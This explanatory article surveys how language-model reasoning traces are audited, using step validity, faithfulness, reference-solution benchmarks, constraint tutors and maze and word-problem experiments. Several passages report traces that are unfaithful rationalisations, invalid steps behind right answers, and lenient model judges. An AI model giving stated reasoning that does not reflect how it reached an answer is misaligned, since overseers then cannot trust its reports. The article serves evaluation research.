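# Auditing a model's reasoning with and without a known correct path

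## What an audit of reasoning compares, and with what

Auditing a model's reasoning means judging the steps by which an AI model reached an answer, as well as the answer itself. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and answer questions by predicting one token after another. Many write out intermediate steps before answering, and an auditor can check those steps much as a teacher marks the working in a mathematics exam, usually with a worked solution to hand. For many of the questions people ask models, nobody has a worked solution, so the auditor has to decide what else to compare the steps with.

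Here, a reasoning trace means the steps a model writes out before or with its answer. The internal computation is what happens in the network's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, as it produces the trace and the answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes two ways the trace can fail to match the computation. The network may in effect have settled on an answer within the first few tokens, so that the sound-looking derivation that follows played no part in it. Or the derivation may be nonsense even though the answer is right.

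An auditor compares a trace with a standard, which may be a worked solution, the rules of arithmetic, the right answer alone, the trace's own earlier lines or the opinion of a panel. A reference path is a standard made up of steps that the auditor knows in advance to be correct for the question. A step is valid if it follows from the question or from what earlier steps established. A trace is faithful to the degree that it describes the computation that produced the answer.

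### Three ways to reduce 16/64

Suppose a model has to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms. The reference path divides both numbers by 16 and gets 1/4. A second trace halves both numbers four times, going through 8/32, 4/16 and 2/8, and also gets 1/4. A third crosses out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator, which leaves 1/4.

Striking out the sixes to reduce 16/64 to 1/4 is an old classroom curiosity. *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (Ekhad, 2017) cites an extensive 1979 study of such cases by R.P. Boas, and MathWorld's encyclopedia entry *Anomalous Cancellation* lists four two-digit proper fractions for which the method works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Algebra shows why there are so few. If the numerator has the digits a and b, and the denominator the digits b and c, then striking out b leaves the value unchanged only when 10ab = c(9a + b). For 16/64, both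 sides equal 60. For 16/65, they equal 60 and 75, so striking out the sixes gives the wrong value, 1/5, which equals 13/65.

All three traces reach the correct answer, but only the first matches the reference path. The first two follow the rules of arithmetic, which allow dividing the top and bottom of a fraction by the same non-zero number. The third does not, because no rule allows deleting a digit. To check whether a trace follows the rules, the auditor has to examine the operation used in each step. A program that only compared the value of each line with the value of the line before would miss the error in the third trace, since 16/64 does equal 1/4. The verdict also depends on what the model has already shown in the trace. If it had first worked out that 10ab = c(9a + b) holds for these digits, striking out the sixes would have been a valid step.

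None of these checks shows where the 1/4 came from. A model that met "16/64 = 1/4" many times in training could retrieve the answer and then write out a division by 16, so its trace would be valid but unfaithful. If another model deleted the digits and said so, its trace would be faithful even though the method is invalid. Correctness, validity and faithfulness therefore need different evidence. An auditor can check the answer with an answer key alone, but needs the trace and a standard for its steps to judge whether they are valid. To find out whether those steps produced the answer, the auditor needs evidence about the model as well as its text, for instance from altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes, or from testing a proposed circuit (a subset of the network's components thought to be the mechanism).

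### Why a right answer may not be enough

Ekhad retells a story in which the writer Haim Shapira "simplified" 64/16 in front of his students by striking out the sixes, which gives the correct answer, 4. A whole minute passed before a student objected. Ekhad adds that the example is a good way to quiet students who complain about getting zero for a right answer reached by a wrong method. It is a good reply because a teacher also wants the mark to reflect whether the student can simplify the next fraction.

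In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models. They argue that three quite different processes can produce the same answer, and that an accuracy score does not distinguish between them. Memorisation is the near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen. Comprehension, in their unusual sense of the word, is choosing an answer by learned association. Reasoning is searching through intermediate steps, where both the next step and when to stop depend on what the search has found so far. For example, one widely used test includes a question on the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, which a model that has stored the phrase "appeal to ignorance" can answer without searching.

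Contamination, the presence of test material or very similar material in the training data, makes the processes still harder to separate. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school-mathematics problems of a certain type and another that has seen ten thousand. The first may have to reason through the next problem while the second only repeats a familiar pattern, but both earn the same mark. They add that accuracy gives developers little help in debugging. If people rely on the trace itself, for example to teach or to steer a software agent, one bad step can do damage even when the final answer is right. They also cite audits of existing benchmarks that found ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, and corrections that changed accuracies and even the ranking of models.

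Their remedy is to grade claims about reasoning by the evidence behind them. At Level 0 a researcher reports only whether answers were right. At Level 1 the researcher publishes the traces too but does not test them, which Nwadike and colleagues still count as weak evidence, because a trace may be a rationalisation after the fact. At Level 2 somebody, or some program, checks every step. Take N traces, where trace j has Tⱼ steps and vⱼₜ is 1 if step t passes and 0 if it fails. They then define

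- the step validity rate, SVR = (1/N) Σⱼ (1/Tⱼ) Σₜ vⱼₜ, which averages the share of steps that pass;
- the verified solution rate, VSR = (1/N) Σⱼ Πₜ vⱼₜ, which is the share of traces in which every step passes.

A ten-step trace with one bad step contributes 0.9 to the first average and 0 to the second. The second average penalises long traces. If each step had an independent 99 per cent chance of passing, all the steps in a hundred-step trace would pass only about 37 per cent of the time.

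To test faithfulness, they propose changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as it should. In the trace that halves four times, the auditor could replace 4/16 with 4/12 and let the model continue. If the model computes its answer from the written steps, it should now finish with 1/3. If it still writes 1/4, the written steps probably had little effect on the answer, although a model that noticed the discrepancy with the question and corrected it without saying so would produce the same result.

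Nwadike and colleagues argue from published work and report no new experiment. They make a convincing case that accuracy does not establish how a model reached its answer. It is less certain that reading the trace does, since they acknowledge earlier findings that answers can stay the same when the stated reasoning is paraphrased, truncated or given planted errors. They treat faithfulness as something for researchers to measure and improve, and do not think that imperfect faithfulness disqualifies traces as evidence. They also point out that outside researchers often cannot access the activations of the leading models, so the trace may be all they can examine.

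Judging only the final answer can also be reasonable. Xiao and Zhu write that most research still evaluates outcomes because correct labels for individual steps are scarce and expensive, and process-based evaluation is often not robust enough. They accept that a model may be right for the wrong reason, and consider judging the whole path the ideal. But someone who needs a single fraction reduced, and can confirm the result independently, doesn't need to check how the model got there.

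### Four criteria and the knowledge they require

Auditors check more than whether the steps are valid. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the methods in use, found the practice highly inconsistent, and sorted it under four criteria. The criteria differ a good deal in what the auditor has to know beforehand.

| Criterion | What the auditor asks of a step | What the auditor must know |
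|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Does it agree with the question and with the facts? | The question, and a reliable source for any fact the question does not supply |
| Validity | Does it follow from earlier steps, or calculate correctly? | What entails what, or how to do the calculation |
| Coherence | Have earlier steps supplied everything it relies on? | Which inferences a writer may leave out |
| Utility | Does it help to reach the right answer? | A worked solution or, in a looser sense, only the right answer |

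Factuality is easiest to check when the question comes with the relevant fact. If a supplied document gives Einstein's birth year as 1879 and the trace gives 1789, the auditor can find the error by comparing the two. Other facts have to be looked up, and Lee and Hockenmaier consider checking subtle common-sense knowledge an open problem.

Coherence is the most subjective of the four. A step such as "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing earlier in the trace accounts for the 42. Shuffling the steps of a good trace also makes it incoherent, because steps then appear before the ones they depend on, even though each may still be deducible from the question and therefore valid. But every writer leaves some steps out, and annotators can disagree about which ones are necessary. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of the statement that a part of something is present in that thing, which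 the annotators of one dataset marked as a necessary step and those of another marked as unnecessary.

Utility has two definitions, and only the narrower one requires a reference path. In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four numbers using simple arithmetic, and one solution is 5 + 7 = 12, 12 − 6 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24. The step 5 + 7 = 12 makes progress, in the survey's term, because it belongs to a correct solution. Under the looser definition, the auditor has a model continue from the step many times and records how often it reaches the right answer. This requires an answer key but no worked solution, which is why developers of process reward models (models trained to score each step of a trace) have found it attractive.

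The trace that deletes the sixes fails only on validity. It does well on the other three criteria because it uses the numbers in the question, relies on nothing unexplained and reaches 1/4. Lee and Hockenmaier identify such invalid but useful steps as the main reason why validity and utility scores diverge, and they warn that these steps can lead people to overestimate a model's reasoning. They mention that the literature also calls these steps "unfaithful reasoning", but in the sense used here, a model that deletes digits and says so is faithful.

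### Does an audit presuppose a target path?

One objection to auditing reasoning is that an auditor who judges the steps must already know where they should lead. The objection is ambiguous about how much the auditor must know, and its plausibility depends on the answer.

Read strictly, a known correct path means one particular path that the auditor must have. This suits tasks whose solutions take the form of a graph, with things or people as nodes and each step as a link between two of them. Lee and Hockenmaier explain that a program can then check whether the trace has the right links in the right order, but that the method does not carry over to tasks without so clear a symbolic form, such as common-sense questions or harder mathematics. Another difficulty is the number of correct paths. Even 16/64 can be simplified in eight ways by division alone, because the common factor of 16 can be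 divided out all at once or as any ordered series of twos, fours and eights. For 32/128 there are sixteen ways, and each further factor of two doubles the count. Xiao and Zhu note that a complex problem has exponentially many valid paths and that nobody can list the steps of them all. The grader could instead accept any trace equivalent to the reference, but it would need rules of arithmetic to recognise that four halvings are equivalent to one division by 16, and much of the audit would then depend on those rules rather than on the reference path.

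Perhaps the auditor needs only rules for which steps are allowed. Nwadike and colleagues take a similar position. They call a trace valid when its steps are locally correct under the rules of the problem's domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They recommend mechanical checks where possible, such as verifying arithmetic, testing constraints, checking a formal proof, and replaying an agent's tool calls. With such rules, an auditor can approve a route that nobody has taken before, without knowing a correct path beforehand.

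Rules have limits. A step can be valid and still lead away from the answer, as when a model turns 16/64 into 48/192. Judging each step is also awkward in long traces where a model makes an error and later withdraws it. Lee and Hockenmaier note that a single score per step cannot distinguish an error the model went on to correct from one it left standing. Many subjects have no agreed rules, and for these Nwadike and colleagues would use a judge with a written rubric and treat the result as weaker evidence. Having a model judge its own reasoning is a doubtful substitute, because it may confidently endorse a step that does not follow from the one before, as Sun, Zuo and colleagues warn in *FACT-E*.

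On the weakest reading, the auditor needs some view of what good reasoning is. This is hard to deny. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* introduced a method that scores steps for redundancy as well as validity, because a correct result can hide unnecessary steps as well as logical errors. An auditor who values economy might therefore mark down the four halvings against the single division, though both are equally valid arithmetic. But this reading excludes very little. Even a person who marks only final answers has a view, namely that only answers count. Holding such a view requires no knowledge of the question being audited, so an auditor could accept this reading and still audit reasoning on problems that nobody has solved. However, a general view can include a preference for a particular path. Someone convinced that the proper way to reduce a fraction is to find the greatest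 common divisor will find fault with the halvings, perhaps without ever noticing that they have used a reference path.

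## Scoring a trace against a reference solution

An auditor who has a worked solution can compare the trace with it step by step. Researchers have automated this comparison in several benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), many of them for multimodal models, which process images or video as well as text. The score is easy to compute, but it measures how closely a trace resembles one particular solution, and a correct trace may differ greatly from it.

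### Splitting, matching and counting

A program splits the trace into steps, looks for each reference step among them, counts the matches and turns the counts into a score. Usually a language model, called the judge, does the splitting and matching. In *MME-CoT* (2025), a benchmark of questions about images, the judge is GPT-4o and the reference is a list of key steps for each question. Recall is the share of key steps that appear in the trace, and precision is the share of the trace's own steps that are correct. The final score is

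F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which is low whenever either of the two is low. *THINK-Bench* (2025) adopts the same two measures. The names are not stable, though. What *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025) calls precision is the share of reference steps that the trace recovers, which is recall in the other benchmarks.

Benchmarks also differ in how they define a correct step. In *VCR-Bench* (2025), which uses questions about videos, a step is incorrect if it contradicts the reference or has no match in it. In *MME-CoT*, the judge decides whether the step is correct.

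The choice affects how the three ways of reducing 16/64 are scored. Suppose the reference has three steps: the greatest common divisor of 16 and 64 is 16; divide both numbers by 16; the answer is 1/4. The trace that halves four times has four steps, and only the last, 1/4, matches the reference. The trace that deletes the sixes has two steps, the deletion and the answer, and again only the answer matches.

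| Trace | Recall | Precision, counting matched steps | F1 | Precision, counting correct steps | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by 16 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| Halves four times | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.29 | 4/4 | 0.50 |
| Deletes the sixes | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 | 1/2 | 0.40 |

If precision counts matched steps, the invalid trace scores higher than the valid one because it is shorter and has fewer unmatched steps. Counting correct steps instead puts the two in the right order, but the judge then needs the rules of arithmetic as well as the reference, and the halvings still get only half marks. That low score depends on the choice of reference and doesn't mean that halving is the worse method. If the auditor had chosen the halvings as the reference, the trace that divides by 16 would have scored 0.29. Reporting the two measures separately loses less information. *Seeing is Not Reasoning*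 (2025) does this for questions about physical scenes, with one measure for the share of correct steps and another for the coverage of key steps. The halvings would get 1 for correctness and 1/3 for coverage, so a reader could at least tell that the steps are sound.

A more flexible judge might accept the four halvings as a division by 16 done in stages. The grading instructions in *DRT* (2026) count a reference step as matched even if the trace merges it with another or splits it up, so a careful judge following them could give the halvings a good score. The judge also separately counts valid steps that the reference does not require, such as checking a result or trying another method, and the reward computation caps the credit for them.

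Language models are not always careful judges of how well a trace matches a reference. In *VERIFY*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2025) collected visual puzzles, mainly from China's civil service examination, and had people write out the reasoning for each. They then asked three language models to rate, out of 10, how well OpenAI's o1 model's traces for 40 of the puzzles agreed with the human reference. o1 had answered only 6 of the 40 correctly, yet its average ratings ranged from 6.35 to 8.35. Bi and colleagues conclude that the judges reward superficial similarity. They acknowledge that a wrong answer can follow mostly sound reasoning, so the ratings might be less inflated than they look. The effect of rewriting the reference is harder to explain away. After a language model expanded the human reasoning and divided it into stages, one judge's average rating for the same o1 traces, with the final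 choices left out, rose from 6.60 to 8.10.

They also report that judges gave higher ratings when the trace included its final choice, even though the choice was usually wrong. Their figures show this for the two DeepSeek judges, but the third judge, Llama 3.3, gave lower ratings in every such comparison.

### Several references for one problem

He, Zhang and Roth (2024), in *SocREval*, objected that human "gold-standard" reasoning may not be unique and is laborious to collect. One response is to collect several reference solutions and keep the best score. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* uses three per task, and *MME-CoT* computes recall against whichever solution method fits best.

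*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) examines this remedy more closely. It introduces STEPSTEM, a benchmark of 283 graduate-level problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Each problem includes a picture that is necessary for the solution or at least greatly shortens it. Eight experts prepared the reference solutions, which average 7.2 steps, and a little under half of the steps are visual. To find alternative solutions, the experts worked out different strategies themselves and asked models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 for suggestions. They kept an alternative only if it was correct and substantially different from the solutions they already had.

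To compare a trace with one reference, a program first estimates how similar each written step in the trace is to each written step in the reference. It then pairs the steps using dynamic programming, a way of finding the best arrangement without trying each one. The pairing may skip steps but must keep their order, so if the reference's second step goes with the trace's fourth, its third cannot go with the trace's first. The program scores the visual steps by comparing regions of the model's drawings with regions that the experts marked. These results make up a local score, L. A judge then reads the whole trace and reports what share of the reference's key points it covers, which is the global score, G. The combined score is √((L² + G²)/2), so a trace with L = 0.6 and G = 0.8 would get about 0.71. When a problem has several references, the program repeats the comparison with each and keeps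 the highest result.

The benchmark's developers found that the same trace can get substantially different scores under different references. They chart the gaps but give no figures for them. They point out that a low score against one reference may only mean that the model took another legitimate route. Their worked example asks for the angular momentum of two masses rotating about a point. One reference adds up the contributions of the individual masses, while the other uses the inertia tensor, which summarises how the mass is distributed. GPT-5.4, paired with an image generator, took the first route, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the second. Both got the right answer, but they scored 0.65 and 0.70 against the closest reference. A third model, whose answer lacked part of one component, got 0.36. The correct solutions scored higher than the incorrect one here, but they still lost about a third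 of the marks.

Part of the combined score depends on the form of the reference. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy on problems with written answers, 38.29 per cent, but they produce only text and so got zero for every visual step. Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces with correct answers averaged 42.86 out of 100, while traces with wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which can draw, averaged 64.73. The developers regard the inability to draw intermediate diagrams as a real limitation, which is reasonable if the aim is to test that skill, but the comparison would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the reasoning is valid.

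The developers also found good qualitative agreement between the scores and those of three human experts on 20 problems. But the experts counted how many reference steps each trace covered in order, from the first step until the first omission. Under that rule the four halvings would get zero, because they never mention the greatest common divisor. The agreement shows that the program measures closeness to a reference roughly as people do, but not that closeness is a fair way to score a correct path missing from the reference.

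Taking the closest reference helps only if somebody has thought of a path like the model's. With the halvings added to the list, the score of the trace that halves four times rises from 0.29 to 1. But a trace could also rewrite 16/64 as 2⁴/2⁶, subtract the exponents to get 2⁻² and finish with 1/4. This trace would match only the answer, even if the list contained all eight ways of reducing the fraction by division. In STEPSTEM, only 72 of the 283 problems have a second reference, including just one of the 30 mathematics problems, and 14 have a third. The experts also discarded problems for which they could not agree on a verifiable step-by-step solution, so the benchmark leaves out the problems whose references would be hardest to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 helped propose alternatives and were then evaluated on the benchmark, so the list may favour the routes those models tend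 to take.

### Points that correct paths share

An auditor could look for the points that all correct paths pass through instead of listing whole paths. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*, call these points decision pivots and define them as minimal, verifiable checkpoints, such as a key fact or inference. For example, a medical diagnosis might depend on one symptom that every sound explanation has to mention.

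Cho and colleagues' method finds pivots without a reference path, but it needs the right answer. A model answers each question several times, and the program keeps the traces that reach the right answer. When the model gets a question wrong, the program reveals the answer and keeps the model's explanation of why that answer is right. A second version of the model, with extra training on the subject, lists the points that most of these traces share and rewrites them as one short explanation. The program accepts the explanation only if it leads the original model to the right answer. Cho and colleagues mainly use the explanations for training, but they also score a trace by the F1 overlap between its pivots and those of the short explanation.

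The method assumes that such points exist and that a majority of sampled traces will reveal them. Neither assumption holds for 16/64. There are eight ways to reduce it by division, and each of the intermediate fractions 8/32, 4/16 and 2/8 appears in exactly four of them, so none has a majority and the answer is the only point common to all eight. But a model's samples may not be spread evenly over the eight. If the model usually halves, most traces will contain all three intermediate fractions, and a trace that divides directly by 16 will appear to have missed three pivots. If the model usually deletes the sixes, the deletion will become a pivot, because those traces also reach the right answer. A majority vote shows what the model tends to do, which may differ from what a correct solution must do.

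Cho and colleagues tested whether pivots exist by having people mark them for 500 questions. They counted a pivot as found if at least one of the sampled traces mentioned it. Each model found between 85 and 96 per cent of the pivots with ten samples per question, and between 93 and 97 per cent with 500. The models can evidently produce the points that people consider decisive. But the test doesn't show that a pivot is necessary, because it doesn't look for correct traces that avoid it. Cho and colleagues claim only that their method should help where a task has a strict bottleneck of this kind, not that all reasoning tasks have one.

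There is little evidence yet that overlap with pivots is a better score for a trace than ROSCOE, an older set of general scores. Training on examples chosen by overlap gave an accuracy of 46.6 per cent on a logic test, 23.6 per cent on a medical test and 68.0 per cent on a mathematics test. Training on examples chosen by ROSCOE gave 46.9, 23.3 and 67.7 per cent. These differences are comparable to the standard errors.

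### Constraints instead of paths

Designers of tutoring software faced the same problem with students. A model-tracing tutor, which John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University developed, contains rules that generate the steps of a solution and rules that generate common mistakes. The tutor compares each of the student's steps with what these rules can produce. It can give precise help at each step, but it can't distinguish a valid step that no rule produces from an error.

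In the early 1990s the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed checking constraints instead. A constraint has two parts, a condition that says when it applies and a condition that must then hold. For reducing fractions, an auditor might write:

- if a step replaces a/b with c/d, then a × d must equal b × c;
- if the trace presents c/d as the final answer, then c and d must have no common factor greater than 1.

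The tutor doesn't tell the student how to proceed, and intervenes only if the work violates a constraint. Ohlsson assumes that no correct solution passes through a state that violates the basic principles of the subject. The division by 16, the four halvings and the powers of two all satisfy the two constraints above, without anyone having to anticipate them.

The constraints also accept the deletion of the sixes, because they test only the fractions in the trace and not the operation between them. The auditor could add a constraint on deleting digits, but only after thinking of that mistake. A constraint-based tutor with too few constraints accepts unsound work, whereas a model-tracing tutor with too few paths on file rejects sound work.

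Constraints do not always remove the need for a solution either. Antonija Mitrovic, a computer scientist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, used Ohlsson's approach in SQL-Tutor, which teaches students to write database queries. Some of its constraints concern the grammar of the query language and apply to any problem. Others check whether a query answers the student's question by comparing it with a correct query that a teacher has to supply, while allowing for different ways of writing the same thing.

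### Using the reference as evidence

A judge can also consult a reference without requiring the trace to match it. In *ReProbe* (2025), the judge receives the correct solution but is instructed to decide whether each step of the trace is logically correct and relevant. If every step is correct and the trace reaches the reference answer, the judge reports no errors, even when the steps differ from those in the reference.

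*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2026) makes this use of the reference explicit. For each step of a trace, a language model lists the relevant sentences of the question, reference steps and other steps of the trace. The model then explains whether the step is correct, names the type of any error, and labels the step +1 or −1. It labels the whole trace in a single pass, guided by five worked examples. A step may correspond to several reference steps or to none. In the four halvings, for example, the model could approve 4/16 because it follows from 8/32 earlier in the trace, even though neither fraction appears in the reference.

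Rizvi and colleagues compared these labels with human ones on two small samples. The labels agreed for 87.5 per cent of steps in 30 school-level word problems and 76.2 per cent in 56 competition problems. A rival method, which judges a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer, did about equally well, at 87.3 and 76.4 per cent, but used 2.3 times as many tokens. SPARE tends to be lenient. It caught about 70 per cent of the steps that people had marked wrong when a step corresponded to a single reference step, and about 67 per cent when several reference steps were involved.

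The labels are used to train process reward models, which can score traces for problems that have no reference. These models were also lenient. On the competition problems in ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, a reward model with 8 billion parameters recognised 91.6 per cent of the correct solutions but located the first error in only 6.1 per cent of the flawed ones. A smaller model of a newer type scored 89.2 and 16.0 per cent. A model trained on human labels scored 90.1 and 48.0 per cent, but it had about six times as much training data, so the human labels may account for only part of its advantage.

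SPARE also depends on the reference being right. Rizvi and colleagues used the clean solutions that come with existing datasets and did not test references that contain mistakes. They expect any scoring errors this causes to stay close to the faulty step, because the method compares each step with only a few others.

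## Experiments in which the correct path is known exactly

For some tasks, a program can produce a correct trace for any question and check a model's trace line by line, so an auditor does not need a person's worked solution. Researchers have used such tasks to measure how often a right answer comes with a valid trace, and to test whether a model needs valid traces in its training data to answer well. Even a perfect score on these checks would not establish that a trace is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

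### Replaying a search through a maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained language models to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the search algorithm A* explored it, and the resulting route, which they call the plan.

A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. For each cell n it calculates f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) estimates the steps remaining, here as the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm closes the open cell with the lowest f, adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, and repeats until it closes the goal. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the neighbour (1, 4) has f = 1 + 2 = 3 and the neighbour (0, 3) has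 f = 1 + 4 = 5, so A* explores (1, 4) first. The trace records each action with the cell's coordinates and its values of g and h, for example "create 1 4 c1 c2" and later "close 1 4 c1 c2".

A program called a validator checks a model's trace by replaying it while keeping its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace at the first illegal action, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that is not on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never closes the goal, or one whose search leads to a different plan from the one the model gives. Valmeekam and colleagues don't list closing a cell that doesn't have the lowest f as an error, and they say they did not check for optimality. The validator may therefore accept a search that A* would not have carried out, since even here the standard is closer to a set of rules than to a single reference path.

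The models had about 380 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from 500,000 mazes. One model trained on mazes without loops, generated by Wilson's algorithm. It found a correct plan for 79.9 per cent of new mazes of that type, and 97.7 per cent of those correct plans had valid traces. Another model trained on Searchformer-style mazes, which have randomly placed walls. It found a correct plan for 56.2 per cent of new mazes, and 81.1 per cent of those correct plans had valid traces.

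Traces were valid less often when searches were longer. In a smaller experiment, the training traces ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 67.8 per cent of plans were correct and 87.9 per cent of the correct plans had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the figures were 16.2 and 51.8 per cent.

Valmeekam and colleagues' totals don't support their strong claim of a "pronounced lack of correlation" between correct plans and valid traces. Across five types of maze, the model trained on Wilson mazes produced 2,130 valid traces in 5,000 attempts, and all but about 45 of these accompanied a correct plan. Only about 4 per cent of its correct plans had invalid traces. Some of this agreement arises because the validator rejects a trace that doesn't match the plan. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a correct plan does not guarantee a valid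 trace and becomes weaker evidence of one as the search gets longer.

They got a more surprising result when they shuffled the traces among the training mazes, so that each maze kept its correct plan but was paired with the trace of a search through a different maze. Models trained on these swapped traces never produced a valid trace. On Wilson mazes they still found correct plans 83.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the model trained on correct traces, and compared with 10.0 per cent for a model trained on plans alone. On Searchformer-style mazes, swapping raised accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent. Accuracy dipped when only some of the traces were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the traces matters more than their meaning.

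They then applied reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. The table shows the results for mazes of the type each model had trained on.

| Mazes and traces used in training | Correct plans, before → after | Valid traces among correct plans, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
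| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy in every row, but validity nearly halved for the Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces. Even the share of all mazes with both a correct plan and a valid trace fell, from about 46 to 39 per cent. The same training left validity almost unchanged on Wilson mazes, so it doesn't always reduce validity.

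Trace length did not reliably indicate how hard a problem was. For the model trained on Wilson mazes, the rank correlation between its trace lengths and those of A* was 0.98 on Wilson mazes and 0.02 on Searchformer-style ones. The model solved only five of 100 grids where the start and goal lay in open space, and it often generated text until it reached its length limit.

### Word problems that grow longer

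In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on iGSM, a collection of computer-generated school mathematics problems. A typical problem relates the number of manatees in each salt marsh to the number of glands in each manatee, and asks how many organs the marsh contains. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts, and 21 + 18 = 16. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities depend on which others.

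A checker uses that record to test whether a trace defines every name before using it, calculates each quantity from exactly the prescribed inputs, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the quantity in the question. Puduppully and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models, built like OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, on problems needing up to 15 operations. All the training traces were valid and contained no unnecessary steps. The researchers then tested the models on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths.

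| Operations | Correct answer | Correct answer and valid trace | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% |

The fall from 98.3 to 39.7 per cent has two causes. The model answered fewer of the longer problems correctly, and more of its correct answers had invalid traces. On problems with 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. The checker could not parse 352 of these traces, but 384 passed every test of form and arithmetic and failed only when compared with the problem. Some traces reached the correct answer by luck. In 119, for instance, the model calculated a wrong value and later multiplied it by zero.

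In another 234 traces, a step used the wrong quantity but its value was unaffected, so the checker may be too strict. In one sample problem, the number of salivary glands in each manatee and the number of manatees in each marsh are both 21. A trace that establishes this and then adds the second number instead of the first fails the check, although the step follows from the earlier ones. If all 234 traces were sound in this way, the share of correct answers with invalid traces would be 21.7 per cent instead of 31.6. The checker is also too lenient, because it does not test whether a step adds or multiplies its inputs. At 23 operations, 109 traces passed the check but had wrong answers.

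Clean traces helped the models answer correctly. At 23 operations, a model trained on clean traces got 58.0 per cent right, while one trained without traces got 17.7 per cent, little better than the roughly 15 per cent it would have scored by always answering zero. A model trained on swapped traces got 17.4 per cent. Its score of 82 per cent over the whole training range is not evidence that swapped traces helped, because that range contained many short problems and a model trained without traces scored 88 per cent. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the longer word problems require more successive calculations than a network can do in one pass, whereas the mazes all fit on the same grid.

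A trace can help even if part of it is invalid. In another experiment, they scrambled the words in the first tenth of the sentences in each training trace. The model trained on these traces scored 60.1 per cent at 23 operations, as good as the model trained on clean ones, although none of its own traces passed the check. The check is strict, since one unreadable passage fails the whole trace, but that passage would also be useless to a reader.

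Puduppully and colleagues also examined brevity, which the iGSM paper had taken as a sign that its models plan ahead. On problems requiring 15 operations, 99.9 per cent of the clean model's traces contained no unnecessary quantities. When the training traces calculated every quantity in the problem, the figure fell to 40.2 per cent. The original training problems always asked about the last quantity in a chain, and when the researchers asked about an earlier one, the model sometimes continued towards the last. An auditor who treated a short trace as evidence of planning would partly be measuring the style of the training data.

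The exact rates are uncertain. A second training run answered 47.3 per cent of 23-operation problems correctly, compared with 58.0 per cent in the first, although 68 per cent of the correct answers had valid traces in both runs. Tian Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM, had reported correct answers with valid traces on 76.8 per cent of problems of that length, almost twice the 39.7 per cent found here.

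### Replacing a question with one that has a reference path

Most questions don't come with a program that can write the correct trace. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) explain that auditing is then difficult because there may be no standard procedure, models can word the same step in many ways, and nobody can search all the possible routes for the best one. They instead used eight computational tasks with known procedures, including prime factorisation, filling a region of a grid, and the Game of 24. They instructed models to write every step in a fixed format so that a program could compare the model's trace with one it had generated itself.

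Lu and colleagues call an exploration systematic if every move is allowed, it reaches a goal, and no part of it is superfluous. A part is superfluous if removing it would leave a valid trace with the same number of goals and dead ends. Asked to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 repeatedly before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2) = 24. Its answer and arithmetic were correct, but it had not kept track of what it had already tried. Another model, QwQ-32B, repeated a similar loop 90 times and ran out of tokens.

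They also show how easy tests can hide unsystematic search. Suppose a model searches a branching tree of d levels for any one of m goals, and at each level has probability q of keeping the branch it needs. They put its chance of success at

p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.9 and ten goals, p is more than 99.9 per cent for 6 levels, 73 per cent for 21 levels and 14 per cent for 41 levels. These numbers are only illustrative, because the formula assumes that the model misses each goal independently, when it would miss goals on the same branch together.

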